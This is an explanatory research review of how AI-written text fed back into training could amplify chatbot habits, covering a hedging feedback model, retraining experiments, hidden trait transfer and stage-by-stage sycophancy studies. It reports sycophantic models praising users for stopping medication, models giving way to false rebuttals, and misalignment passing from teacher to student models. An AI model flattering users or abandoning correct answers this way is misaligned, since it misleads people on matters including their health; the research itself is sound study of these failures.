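The following model is an illustration, not an estimate for any real chatbot. Human text has trait level *h*, and AI-written text makes up a share *m* of each training corpus. A base model learns whatever average level *c* its corpus has. Later training, meaning SFT and preference training, then adds *s*, so the chatbot writes at level *c* + *s*. Once people have posted its replies, the next corpus has the level

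next *c* = (1 − *m*)*h* + *m*(*c* + *s*)

The corpus stops changing when the next level equals the current one, which happens at

*c* = *h* + *ms*/(1 − *m*)

If *h* is 1 hedge per 100 words and *s* is 2, the first chatbot, trained only on human text, hedges 3 times per 100 words. With the same values, the corpus settles at 1.30 hedges per 100 words if *m* is 0.13, roughly the AI share Pangram found among long Reddit posts. It settles at 2.08 if *m* is 0.35, as in some surveys of recent web pages, and at 3 if *m* is 0.5.

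At 0.13, the first pass raises the corpus from 1 to 1.26. Each further pass adds only 13% as much as the one before, so the later passes together add just 0.04. The chatbot goes from 3 to 3.30. This is close to a one-time shift, and changing *s* would reduce hedging far more than breaking the loop would. At 0.5, the later passes together add as much as the first, and the chatbot ends at 5.

Taori and Hashimoto prove a more general limit. Suppose training never moves a trait more than δ away from its level in the training data, whatever those data contain. If AI text makes up a constant share *m* of what people add in each round, the model's level then stays within

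δ/(1 − *m*)

of the human level. The chatbot in the illustration ends exactly at this limit, because later training adds the full amount every time. Their result also covers datasets that keep all their old text. Old human text delays the change, but if the AI share of new text stays the same, the corpus eventually reaches the same level.

The right value of *m* depends on which text the model learns the habit from. If it learns how to behave in threads mainly from threads, the relevant figure is the AI share of forum text. If it learns one general tone from all its training text, AI-written forum posts may be only about 0.1% of the relevant text. They would then raise the level from 1 to about 1.002, and AI text from the rest of the web would matter much more.

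Forums also contain text from several companies' chatbots, so *s* in the illustration becomes an average, weighted by how much of each chatbot's text people post. The base models all learn from a similar mixture, but each chatbot keeps whatever its own developer adds. Vu and colleagues found that models trained on one another's output can become more alike on shared tasks and also learn useful things missing from their own data. In *LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), three chatbots repeatedly read and added to a shared pool of posts about Bitcoin. After 60 rounds their answers were almost identical, though the researchers never retrained them.

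### If later training multiplies the habit

Later training might instead multiply the level by *k*, so that a base model with twice as much of the habit becomes a chatbot with twice as much. The corpus then follows

next *c* = (1 − *m*)*h* + *mkc*

and settles at

*c* = (1 − *m*)*h*/(1 − *mk*)

provided that *mk* is below 1. Once *mk* reaches 1, the corpus never settles, because each pass adds at least as much as the one before.

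The table compares adding 2 with multiplying by 3. With *h* = 1, both give a first chatbot with level 3.

| AI share (*m*) | Later training | Corpus after pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | Adds 2 | 1.26 | 1.29 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 0.13 | Multiplies by 3 | 1.26 | 1.36 | 1.40 | 1.43 |
| 0.35 | Adds 2 | 1.70 | 1.95 | 2.03 | 2.08 |
| 0.35 | Multiplies by 3 | 1.70 | 2.44 | 3.21 | No limit |
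| 0.50 | Adds 2 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.75 | 3.00 |
| 0.50 | Multiplies by 3 | 2.00 | 3.50 | 5.75 | No limit |

A habit grows without limit once the AI share reaches 1/*k*, where *k* is the factor by which later training multiplies the habit. That threshold is one half if later training doubles the habit and one third if it triples it. At a share of 13%, later training would have to multiply the habit nearly eightfold to reach the threshold.

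Training could plausibly multiply the frequency of a rare habit. In the idealised form of RLHF that Ferbach and colleagues use, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that depends on how much people like it, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. If 1% of a base model's answers flatter the user and training triples their weight before rescaling, about 3% will flatter afterwards. If 60% flatter at the start, the same tripling raises the share to about 82%. Growth would therefore slow as a habit became common, and "no limit" means growth until the habit appears in every answer or the developer steps in.

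The same threshold appears in Ferbach and colleagues' work on selection. When people pick one of *N* outputs, they can make any kind of output at most *N* times as common. The proof that models stay close to human text applies only when the AI share is below 1/*N*, which is one quarter if people choose among four outputs. Above that share the proof no longer applies, but models won't necessarily drift far.

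### What researchers would have to measure

One generation can't show whether later training adds or multiplies, since both give the same first chatbot and the same first corpus. Researchers would need to train several base models on text with different, known levels of a habit, and then give each one the same later training. They would measure every model before and after. With the numbers used above, the chatbots would come out like this:

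| Base model's level | Later training adds 2 | Multiplies by 3 | Resets to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 3 |

In the last column, later training brings every model to the same level, whatever it learned before, so the corpus changes once and then stays the same. Real training may well fall between these cases, so the useful quantity is the slope, which is how much the chatbot's level rises when the base model's level rises by one unit. The slopes in the table are 1, 3 and 0. The loop can grow without limit only if the slope times the AI share is at least 1.

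The slope may differ between habits. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, the largest models kept less than 15% of a brand preference after fine-tuning, which suggests a slope well below 1 for that trait. Roe and colleagues found that amplification was rare in most of their retraining experiments, but they warn that it can easily occur if a developer keeps updating the same model on feedback that rewards a trait.

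Researchers should measure the slope with a count, such as hedges per 100 words. A score from 1 to 100 can hide multiplication, because it has a ceiling and a score of 40 may not mean twice as much of the habit as a score of 20. They would also need to know what share of the words in the text that teaches the habit is AI-written, and the trait level of the replies people actually post. They should also track human writing, because the formulas assume that *h* never changes. If people start to write like chatbots, human text will do less to limit the loop.

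## What happens when models are retrained on model output: controlled experiments

When researchers train a model on an earlier model's output, the earlier model's habits usually stay about as strong or fade. In the experiments below, habits grew reliably only when each new model started from the previous one and training kept favouring the newest replies over the original model's. Political bias also grew in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, but the way the researchers generated its text probably explains much of the growth. None of the experiments measured hedging, and one measured sycophancy, but not under the kind of training that made other traits grow.

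### A loop with fresh human posts

Kovač and colleagues ran a loop for 20 generations, each of which added 4,000 posts to a shared pool. The newest model wrote a fraction *r* of these posts, and people wrote the rest. At *r* = 1/8, each generation added 500 model posts and 3,500 human ones, so the pool's AI share stayed at 12.5%. Each generation started from a fresh base model, which the researchers picked at random from four with 1 to 2 billion parameters, so only text passed from one generation to the next.

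The researchers ran the retraining loop on five collections of text: two of Reddit posts, two of tweets and one of opening paragraphs from Wikipedia. A larger model, Llama 3.3, scored the quality of the generated texts from 0 to 100.

On a broad collection of tweets, an AI share of 1/16 caused almost no loss of quality or variety. The losses were larger at 1/8 and larger still at 1/4, but stopped growing beyond one half. Pangram's estimate of the AI share is 4.4% for all Reddit posts, which is below 1/16, and 13% for long posts, which is close to 1/8.

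The damage from a given share of AI text varied by dataset. One Reddit collection lost both quality and variety, while the other, drawn from 50 high-quality subreddits, lost little of either. On Wikipedia text, the biggest losses came at intermediate AI shares. Kovač and colleagues suggest that models learn more readily from model text because it is closer to what they already predict. With equal amounts of both, a model might then learn mostly from the AI half, leaving it with too few examples. A toy simulation, with numbers in place of text, reproduced this pattern. If the explanation is right, AI text may have a disproportionately large effect on training for its share of the data.

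### Which human text holds up best

To find out why the collections differed, the researchers divided four of them into 800 smaller sets and ran two chains on each, one with an AI share of 1/8 and one with 1/4. They used regression to see which properties of the human text were associated with larger or smaller losses. The table gives the significant results across the 1,600 chains.

| Human text with more of this | Loss of variety | Loss of quality |
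|---|---|---|
| Varied wording | Larger | Larger |
| Topics forming a single bell-shaped cluster | Larger | Larger |
| Length | No clear effect | Larger |
| Varied meaning | No clear effect | Smaller |
| Positive tone | No clear effect | Smaller |
| Quality | Smaller | Smaller |

Varied wording was the most consistent predictor. A home-repair forum might do badly on these measures because its members write in many different ways about a narrow range of subjects, although their short posts would count in its favor. These are only correlations, but the researchers also deliberately varied the quality of the human posts. Better tweets lost a smaller proportion of their quality, while on Reddit the quality of the original posts made little difference.

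Another experiment by Kovač and colleagues bears on the previous section's question of whether a model learns how to behave in threads mainly from forum text or from all its training text. They trained 200 chains on a mix of Reddit posts, tweets and Wikipedia paragraphs, and had every model generate all three. They found 21 significant links between a property of the human text and a later loss. Eighteen were within the same site. The other three were between different sites, which is about the number expected by chance, since testing the 72 possible links between sites at the 5% level would give three or four false positives.

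The changes in the models' Reddit-style text therefore depended mainly on the Reddit text they were trained on, which is a reason to use the AI share of forums rather than of the whole training set. But the researchers told each model which site to imitate. Someone asking a chatbot about a water heater usually doesn't tell it to sound like Reddit, so the answer may draw on all of its training data.

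### Political tweets drifted toward the middle

To test for political bias, Kovač and colleagues sorted US senators' tweets into left-wing and right-wing sets. They made five mixtures, from entirely left-wing to entirely right-wing, and had Llama 3.3 score the political lean of the tweets each chain produced.

The outcome depended on the starting point. Chains that began with strongly partisan tweets, on either side, became less partisan. Those that began moderately left-wing moved further left, and those that began moderately right-wing ended up left of centre. A team that tested only the moderately left-wing mixture would have reported amplification.

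The researchers think there were two tendencies, one toward neutral statements and one toward the left. The leftward shift was clearer when they excluded neutral tweets, and it varied little among the four base models. This roughly matches the theory of iterated learning, which predicts that a chain moves toward the learner's own expectations wherever it starts.

The closest this experiment comes to measuring hedging is the drift toward neutral statements. Neutral tweets gradually replaced extreme ones, while mildly partisan tweets stayed about as common and nearly all the tweets were still about politics. However, a neutral statement can be completely certain, as in "The Senate votes on Tuesday." Counting words such as "may" and "perhaps" in the generated tweets would show whether hedging also spread.

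### Seven traits, copied from model to model

Roe and colleagues began with models that already had a strong trait, and tested seven such traits: bliss (a mystical, gushing tone), misalignment (here, harmful advice), hopelessness, luck (superstitious optimism), sycophancy, misanthropy and pessimism about Nvidia's shares. The first model in each series learned its trait from a few examples, and each later model learned from text written by the one before it.

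In most of the experiments, every cycle restarted from the same original model, so a trait could pass from one cycle to the next only through the text. The models came from the Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families and had up to 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 questions per trait. In one sycophancy question, the user has stopped taking medication because they feel fine, and asks whether that makes sense.

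The first method was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on replies to requests for advice. Scores rose in a few runs, but small changes could reverse the result. With 24 seed examples, the luck score rose over the cycles when each new model learned from 30 or 40 replies, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. With 250 or 1,000 replies per cycle, bliss stayed roughly level, and in one set of runs it persisted for at least 20 cycles. Real training uses far more text than any of these runs, so the level results are probably the better guide to what happens there.

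The second method is closer to pretraining. Each model continued openings such as "Teenager wins national science competition" into whole documents, and the next model trained on them. Only 12 of 270 runs reached the 15-point threshold for amplification (five for bliss, two for misalignment and five for the Nvidia trait). In the examples that Roe and colleagues describe in detail, the trait grew with 30 documents per cycle and stayed level or faded with 50.

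For the Nvidia trait, the researchers scored general cautiousness rather than pessimism about the company, which they thought was too narrow to last many cycles. One question was whether it is safe to eat a lunch left in a hot car. Cautious advice is not the same as hedging, however. The example reply "I wouldn't touch NVIDIA with a ten-foot pole" is cautious about the shares but doesn't hedge.

### How often growth happened again

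A trait that grows with 30 documents but not with 50 may be drifting at random, which is more likely with small samples. Noise can also count as amplification, because the definition requires only one high score at the fourth cycle or later.

Roe and colleagues checked this by repeating SFT runs in which a trait had grown. In one version they kept the original seed model and changed only the later random choices. In the other they also trained a new seed model. This table combines their results by trait:

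| Trait | Grew again with the same seed model | Grew again with a new seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | 36 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Luck | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Nvidia trait | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Total | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

The growth in luck was probably chance, since it never happened again. Hopelessness grew too often for chance to explain, so some seed models do seem prone to such growth. Among the repeats, sycophancy grew in only one setting, in five of ten attempts.

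The column for new seed models is weaker evidence against growth than it looks. The researchers picked amounts of seed data at which the trait was only just appearing. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 examples raised the seed model's score from about 5 to about 40. Many of the new seed models therefore never picked up the trait, so there was nothing to amplify.

### Preference training that builds on itself

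The third method, direct preference optimization (DPO), produced the most reliable growth. For each prompt, Roe and colleagues paired a reply from the latest model with one from the original model and trained the next model to prefer the latest model's reply. This simulates users who always prefer the newest version.

If *y*⁺ is the preferred reply and *y*⁻ the rejected one, DPO tries to increase

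β × [log(*p*(*y*⁺) / *p*ᵣ(*y*⁺)) − log(*p*(*y*⁻) / *p*ᵣ(*y*⁻))]

Here *p* is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, and *p*ᵣ is the probability that a reference model gives to the same reply. In these experiments, the reference is the model that the cycle started from. Increasing this quantity brings less benefit as it gets larger. A high β makes it large after only a small change in the model, so training stays closer to the reference.

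If every cycle starts from the latest model and uses it as the reference model, β limits how far the model moves in each cycle but not in total. For example, if each cycle can add four points to a trait, ten cycles could add 40. If every cycle instead restarts from the original model and uses that as the reference, β limits the total distance from the original, so the trait can't build up in this way.

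The results fit this explanation. When training continued from the latest model, luck and bliss grew strongly, in some runs nearly to the maximum score, while misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment very little. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the traits mostly didn't grow. The one exception used a large dataset and a learning rate that never decreased, and growth stopped after the second cycle.

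Continuing from the latest model wasn't enough by itself to make a trait grow. Roe and colleagues also trained one model repeatedly on its own documents without restarting it, and found no significant growth. A trait seems to grow only when each round of training shifts the model in the same direction and starts from the model the previous round produced.

The pressure toward the trait in this experiment is artificial because the simulated users never tire of it. Real users might like a slightly warmer chatbot but dislike a gushing one. The researchers note that people may stop preferring a model once a trait becomes extreme.

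Restarting is probably the more realistic case for the loop through forums, at least when a developer pretrains a new base model from scratch. Continued preference training could still strengthen a habit between those restarts, and the next base model would then learn the stronger version from forum posts. Roe and colleagues advise developers who train this way to watch for "exaggerated positivity and excessive hedging", since human graders may reward both.

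### Growth usually came with broken text

For most traits that grew under SFT or document training, the models became less coherent as the trait grew. The chat model with the strongest "lucky" trait ended up writing mainly strings of lucky emojis. Models with the "hopeless" trait apologised over and over, and some just repeated the user's question.

The most common automatic measure of language quality can miss this. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model:

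perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

Repetition is easy to predict, so it lowers perplexity. A model that gives each token of a repeated phrase a probability of 0.9 has a perplexity of only about 1.1 on that phrase, which would look excellent. Roe and colleagues therefore also measured perplexity on short blocks of text without the earlier context, so that the model couldn't use that context to predict the repetition.

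A trait that grows only by making text incoherent is unlikely to last through several rounds of publication, which should limit a feedback loop in practice. Few people would post a string of emojis as advice about a water heater, and a quality filter would probably discard it.

This protection is weakest for sycophancy. The amplified sycophantic models mostly stayed fluent while praising users for stopping medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. Their praise became formulaic, with many sentences of the form "You're not just X, you're Y", but people already post text like that.

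Continued preference training also did less damage. Most of the models that became luckier stayed coherent. Their word choice at first became less predictable, so they weren't just repeating one reply, but their sentences got much shorter. One blissful model told a user, "You aren't the storm. You're the shore," which a reader might find irritating but would still understand.

### Where these chains differ from a forum

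Roe and colleagues' experiments leave out several parts of the forum loop. They tested sycophancy only under SFT and did not test hedging, so neither habit went through the continued preference training that made other traits grow. Their datasets were also tiny compared with a pretraining set. The results suggest that adding ten to a hundred times more examples makes little further difference, but they may not predict what happens in full pretraining.

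After the seed model, the models in the SFT and document chains were also trained only on model text. In the worked model from the previous section, that is an AI share of 100%, with no later training to add to the habit. The formula then predicts no change in the habit, and the results were usually close to that. These chains therefore test whether copying alone makes a trait grow, and it mostly did not.

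Mixing in human posts would probably have weakened the traits further, but giving every new model the same preference training before it wrote anything might have strengthened them by reinforcing them in each generation. A more realistic experiment would train a fresh base model on a mixture of human and model posts, turn it into a chatbot, and add its replies to the training mixture for the next model. None of the studies here combined all these steps.

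A forum also contains text from many chatbots. Kovač and colleagues tried up to 20 models per generation and saw the same general effect of AI share on quality and variety. Vu and colleagues measured how much models converge. They gave one small Llama model science questions and another maths problems, then trained both for 15 rounds on data that was half the two models' output. The similarity of their answers to science questions rose from 0.73 to 0.88, on a scale where 1 means identical. Without the shared output, it fell slightly to 0.70.

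If tone behaves the same way, forum text might make the base model a little warmer at a company whose chatbots are blunt and a little cooler at one whose chatbots are flattering. The models would become more alike, but no more agreeable on average.

### Why political bias grew in GPT-2

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, found more growth than the other two studies. They trained GPT-2 on 1,518 US news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and then trained each new generation on the previous generation's articles. They used a classifier to measure the political lean of the results.

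Only a third of the human articles came from right-leaning outlets, but 53.7% of the first model's articles were right-leaning. The share rose to 67.6% by the sixth generation and then levelled off, so most of the difference from the human articles was already present after one round of training. The later rise of 13.9 points would fall just short of Roe and colleagues' 15-point threshold, although the two scales aren't really comparable.

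| | Wang and colleagues | Kovač and colleagues (political test) | Roe and colleagues (SFT and documents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 | Four models, 1–2 billion parameters | Qwen 3 and Llama 3, 1–70 billion parameters |
| Trait | Political lean | Political lean | Seven others |
| How models chose words | Fixed choice, no randomness | Random sampling | Random sampling |
| Usual result | Growth, then level | Drift toward neutral | Level or weaker |

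The trait alone can't explain the difference, because Kovač and colleagues also studied political lean and mostly saw it shrink. Model size might matter, but Kovač and colleagues used small models too. The method of generating text seems a likelier explanation. Wang and colleagues had GPT-2 generate text deterministically, which normally means taking the most probable next word every time. As in the earlier example of nurses and doctors, always choosing the likeliest option turns a slight majority into a large one. Simulations in the published version of Wang and colleagues' paper (2025) show that bias can grow even without sampling error, as this explanation requires. Repeating their experiment with random sampling would test the explanation directly.

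Generating text this way also tends to cause repetition. One article by the first model repeats "it is a position that he has held for years" four times in a row. By the tenth generation, the text was largely incoherent, even though its perplexity had kept improving. The classifier was trained on real news articles, so its classifications of such text may not be reliable.

Keeping human text in the mixture prevented both problems. The final right-leaning share was 41.9% when Wang and colleagues included a random 10% of the real articles in each round, and 42.7% when they kept all the earlier training data. Both shares were lower than the first model's, and the text stayed readable. In this experiment too, bias grew only when the text deteriorated.

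Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue that growing bias and declining text quality have separate causes. Part of their evidence is a second experiment that started with only centrist articles. Keeping 10% of the real articles preserved text quality, but the centrist share still rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. This is weaker evidence of amplification than it appears, because all the human articles in the experiment came from centrist outlets and the model may simply have been learning to match them. Similarly, a chatbot that became blunter each time it trained on blunt human posts would be learning from people rather than amplifying its own habits.

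They also compared neuron weights across 66 versions of GPT-2. Weight changes in 3,243 of the 9,216 neurons correlated with changes in bias, and those in 1,033 correlated with changes in text quality. The two groups shared 389 neurons. Unrelated groups of these sizes would share about 364 by chance, so the overlap suggests that the groups are largely unrelated. But a test at the 5% significance level would flag about 460 neurons by chance in each group, and a correlation doesn't show that a neuron affects bias or text quality.

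### Traits in text that never mentions them

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, found that a model can pick up a trait from text that doesn't show it, contrary to the assumption behind the experiments above. They instructed a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't in the right format and trained a second copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the "student", on 10,000 of the sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

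More serious traits also passed to students. One teacher had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. The researchers had it write out its reasoning on school maths problems and kept only correct answers that another model judged harmless. Students trained on this reasoning gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers.

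If this happened through AI-written forum posts, removing every flattering sentence from the training data wouldn't be enough, because even a dry answer about pipe fittings could make the next model flatter users more.

However, the effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model, or from two that behave very similarly. Training on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano didn't reliably affect other kinds of model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point, did affect each other.

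Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to explain the condition. Suppose that a teacher and student start with identical parameters and that training moves the teacher's by a small amount Δ*ₜ*. If the student then takes one small step toward imitating the teacher's outputs, on any data at all, its own change Δ*ₛ* satisfies

Δ*ₛ* · Δ*ₜ* ≥ 0

The dot product of two changes is positive when they point in broadly the same direction, so the student never moves away from the teacher and nearly always moves toward it.

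The reason is easiest to see when the student minimises squared error. Let *J* be the matrix describing how the outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. The teacher's outputs have moved by about *J*Δ*ₜ*, and one training step moves the student's parameters by a positive multiple of *J*ᵀ*J*Δ*ₜ*. The dot product of that step with Δ*ₜ* is a positive multiple of ‖*J*Δ*ₜ*‖², which can't be negative. If the student started from different parameters, it would have a different *J* and the argument would fail.

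A base model pretrained from scratch doesn't share a starting point with the chatbots whose posts are in its training data, so hidden signals in forum text seem unlikely to matter much in pretraining. They are a more plausible risk when a developer fine-tunes a model on output from another version of the same model.

Even there, the effect may be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied it in small open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The hidden transfer was strongest when the added set was of moderate size, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights, as developers do in pretraining. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees the direction of one small step but not that many steps add up to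 a noticeable change.

The transfer also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One Qwen model learned to favour wolves from number sequences that followed its standard opening instructions. It then mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favourite animals when those instructions were present and 13% when they were absent, compared with 9% before training. Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether the same explanation applies to the GPT models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

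Roe and colleagues' SFT and document chains gave hidden signals a good chance to work, because they used LoRA and started every cycle from the same model. Traits could have passed both openly and through these signals, but they mostly stayed level or faded.

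## Where agreeableness and other habits enter a model: tests at each training stage

Removing AI-written posts from a chatbot's pretraining data will change little if it flatters people because of its preference training. But if the base model already flatters, the text it learned from matters, and AI-written posts could pass the habit to later models. Tests at successive stages suggest that emotional reassurance and indirect answers rise most in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), while models already defer to a user's claims after pretraining. Researchers disagree about how much preference training adds. None of these tests isolates the effect of AI-written forum posts.

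### Three model families, stage by stage

Most developers release only a finished model, or at best a base model as well. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three small open families (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) whose developers released a checkpoint, or saved copy, after each main stage. They ran three tests on every checkpoint:

- **Rebuttals (SycEval).** The model answers maths and medical questions, and a user argues for a wrong answer, sometimes citing an invented paper. The score is the share of rebuttals that turn a right answer into a wrong one.
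- **Opinions.** The user describes their own views and asks which of two positions the model supports. The score is how often it sides with the user, so 50% is neutral.
- **Social sycophancy (ELEPHANT).** The score averages several measures of reassurance, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing.

All scores are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
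|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

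In every row, the SFT model scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training probably isn't the main cause of sycophancy.

The 92% figure somewhat overstates how much of the agreeableness came from SFT. On the opinion test, a model that ignored the user's views would score 50%. Measured from that baseline, Tülu 3 was 34.8 points too agreeable after SFT and 42.0 after preference training, so SFT produced 83% of the excess agreeableness. OLMo 3's largest increase on this test, 11.7 points, came after preference training, during reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers.

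The tests also give different results for the stages after pretraining. Between the base model and the SFT model, social sycophancy rose by 27 to 35 points, while giving way to rebuttals fell by 8 to 18 points. SmolLM3's rebuttal score dropped to 24.5% during an intermediate stage, then more than doubled in SFT, though it remained below the base model's score.

Base-model scores are the least reliable because these models may ramble or invent a new question instead of answering. A judging model rated only 15% to 48% of their replies on the social test as coherent and relevant, and the table counts only those replies.

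### Reassurance, indirectness and framing

The separate parts of the social test are more useful for the forum loop than the average. These are the ranges across the three families for 3,027 requests for advice:

| | Reassures the user | Answers indirectly | Accepts the user's framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19% | 19% | 63% |
| Base models (coherent replies) | 37–47% | 37–59% | 91–94% |
| After SFT | 65–84% | 87–90% | 90–96% |
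| After preference training | 61–90% | 87–94% | 81–96% |

Base models reassured users about twice as often as people did, and SFT raised the rate much further. Including the garbled replies lowers the base models' rate to between 22% and 30%, not far above the human rate. Accepting the user's framing was already close to its maximum before SFT. Of the three habits, it is the most likely to come from pretraining text, though these results don't show whether AI-written posts contributed.

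Indirectness is the measure closest to hedging, and preference training seems to affect it more than the headline result suggests. In replies to ELEPHANT's r/AmITheAsshole posts, preference training raised indirectness by 18 points in OLMo 3 and 16 in Tülu 3, and lowered it by 4 in SmolLM3. The social score in the first table leaves out indirectness on these posts. It includes indirectness on requests for advice, but the models were already so indirect there after SFT that the score had little room to rise.

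In OLMo 3, the same stage made replies to these posts 14 points more likely to reassure the poster but 17 points less likely to accept the poster's framing.

### Scoring training data with an internal direction

Yang and colleagues also looked for the training data that might be responsible. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers took 450 of the opinion questions and ran each one twice, once with the answer that agrees with the user and once with the other. They then averaged the difference in activations at the answer:

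*v* = average of [*a*(agreeing answer) − *a*(disagreeing answer)]

The result, *v*, is a direction in the model's internal space. To check that *v* was related to sycophancy, they added a multiple of it to the activations while the models answered 20 new prompts. Judged sycophancy, scored from 0 to 100, rose from 23 to about 50 in SmolLM3 and from about 22 to 42 in Tülu 3, but only from 27 to 28 in OLMo 3. Subtracting *v* had a larger effect in OLMo 3 than adding it, lowering the score to 16.

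They then passed samples of training data through the models and measured how far the activations pointed along *v*. SFT and preference examples had broadly similar average scores. But the models trained on 7 to 43 times as many examples in SFT as in preference training, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every family were SFT datasets.

The researchers acknowledge that this is a correlation, so a high score doesn't show that training on an example made the model more sycophantic. The top datasets often contain invented characters and words such as "pleased" and "glad", so the direction may partly track a cheerful tone. Example counts are also weak evidence of how much each stage contributes, because one preference pair may change a model more than one SFT example does. But within the preference data, the preferred replies scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families,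 which suggests that this stage pushes models toward sycophancy to some extent.

The researchers also scored the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which consists of Reddit replies and the votes on them. In every family, these human forum replies scored as less sycophantic than both the SFT and the preference data, which developers use to turn base models into chatbots.

Leading chatbots wrote many of those SFT examples after they had already been through preference training, so a habit that first appears in SFT may have started in another company's preference training. That would also be a feedback loop, but it wouldn't run through forum posts.

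### How preference training could amplify agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the opposing case mathematically, using the same idealised form of RLHF as Ferbach and colleagues. Suppose a user states something false, and a share *p* of the model's possible answers agree with it. If training gives agreeing answers *w* times the average weight of answers that correct the user, the new share that agree is

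*pw* / (*pw* + 1 − *p*)

When *w* is 2, a 20% share of agreeing answers rises to 33%, and when *w* is below 1, the share falls. If a model never agrees with the false claim, training has no agreement to amplify.

Pretraining text can therefore affect a chatbot's habits even if preference training contributes most to them. If AI-written posts raised a base model's share from 20% to 25%, the chatbot's share would rise from 33% to 40%, so a five-point difference would become a seven-point one. This increase is far smaller than the nearly eightfold one that runaway growth would need at an AI share of 13%.

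Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that raters tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues, who cite this work, tested whether reward models (the scoring models used in RLHF) also favour agreement. They wrote prompts containing a user's mistake and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

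On most prompts, then, the reward favoured correcting the user. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. They also found that one chatbot trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than its SFT version. Roe and colleagues found that continued preference training made other traits grow, which fits the same account.

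This is consistent with the stage-by-stage scores, because the theory predicts an increase only where the reward favours agreement, and Yang and colleagues found both increases and decreases. The two teams disagree about which stage is most responsible.

### Conflicting results from the same model

Two tests of OLMo 3 conflict more directly. Blank, Ying and colleagues (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, 2026) tested the same SFT and preference-trained checkpoints on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly. They followed each answer with a challenge such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after preference training. On the rebuttal test in the first table, preference training added only 3.3 points.

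The rebuttals in that test are much more forceful, so OLMo 3 was already giving way 60% of the time after SFT and had less room to get worse. This doesn't explain the whole gap, because the odds of giving way rose about 3.5-fold in one test and only 1.15-fold in the other. For Tülu 3, both teams found a decrease.

Preference data probably explain why OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 differ in how often they give way to challenges. For nearly half of OLMo 3's pairs, the developers took the preferred reply from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Qwen3-32B gave way 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on these pairs alone, it gave way 35% of the time. The rate fell to 0.6% when they swapped the preferred and rejected replies. They also rebuilt Tülu 3's preference data the way these OLMo 3 pairs were built, and its rate more than doubled.

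Preference training made OLMo 3 more sycophantic by passing on a difference between two earlier models. No human rater chose between the replies in the training pairs, so the results don't show that people's preference for flattery caused the increase.

The pairs don't look sycophantic, either. Only 4% were longer conversations, and a search found just 11 in which the user corrected a fact, none of which showed sycophancy. Removing up to 60,000 suspect pairs, chosen by their effect on the model's activations, made little difference. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports a similar result after removing 30,000.

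A habit can thus pass from one model family to another through replies that seem harmless, whereas the hidden signals Cloud and colleagues studied mostly needed the models to share a starting point. Forum text should have a weaker effect, though, because the effect depends largely on the contrast between the preferred and rejected replies in each pair. SFT on the preferred replies alone produced less than half the increase, and pretraining doesn't use rejected replies.

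### Deferring to a claim and backing down

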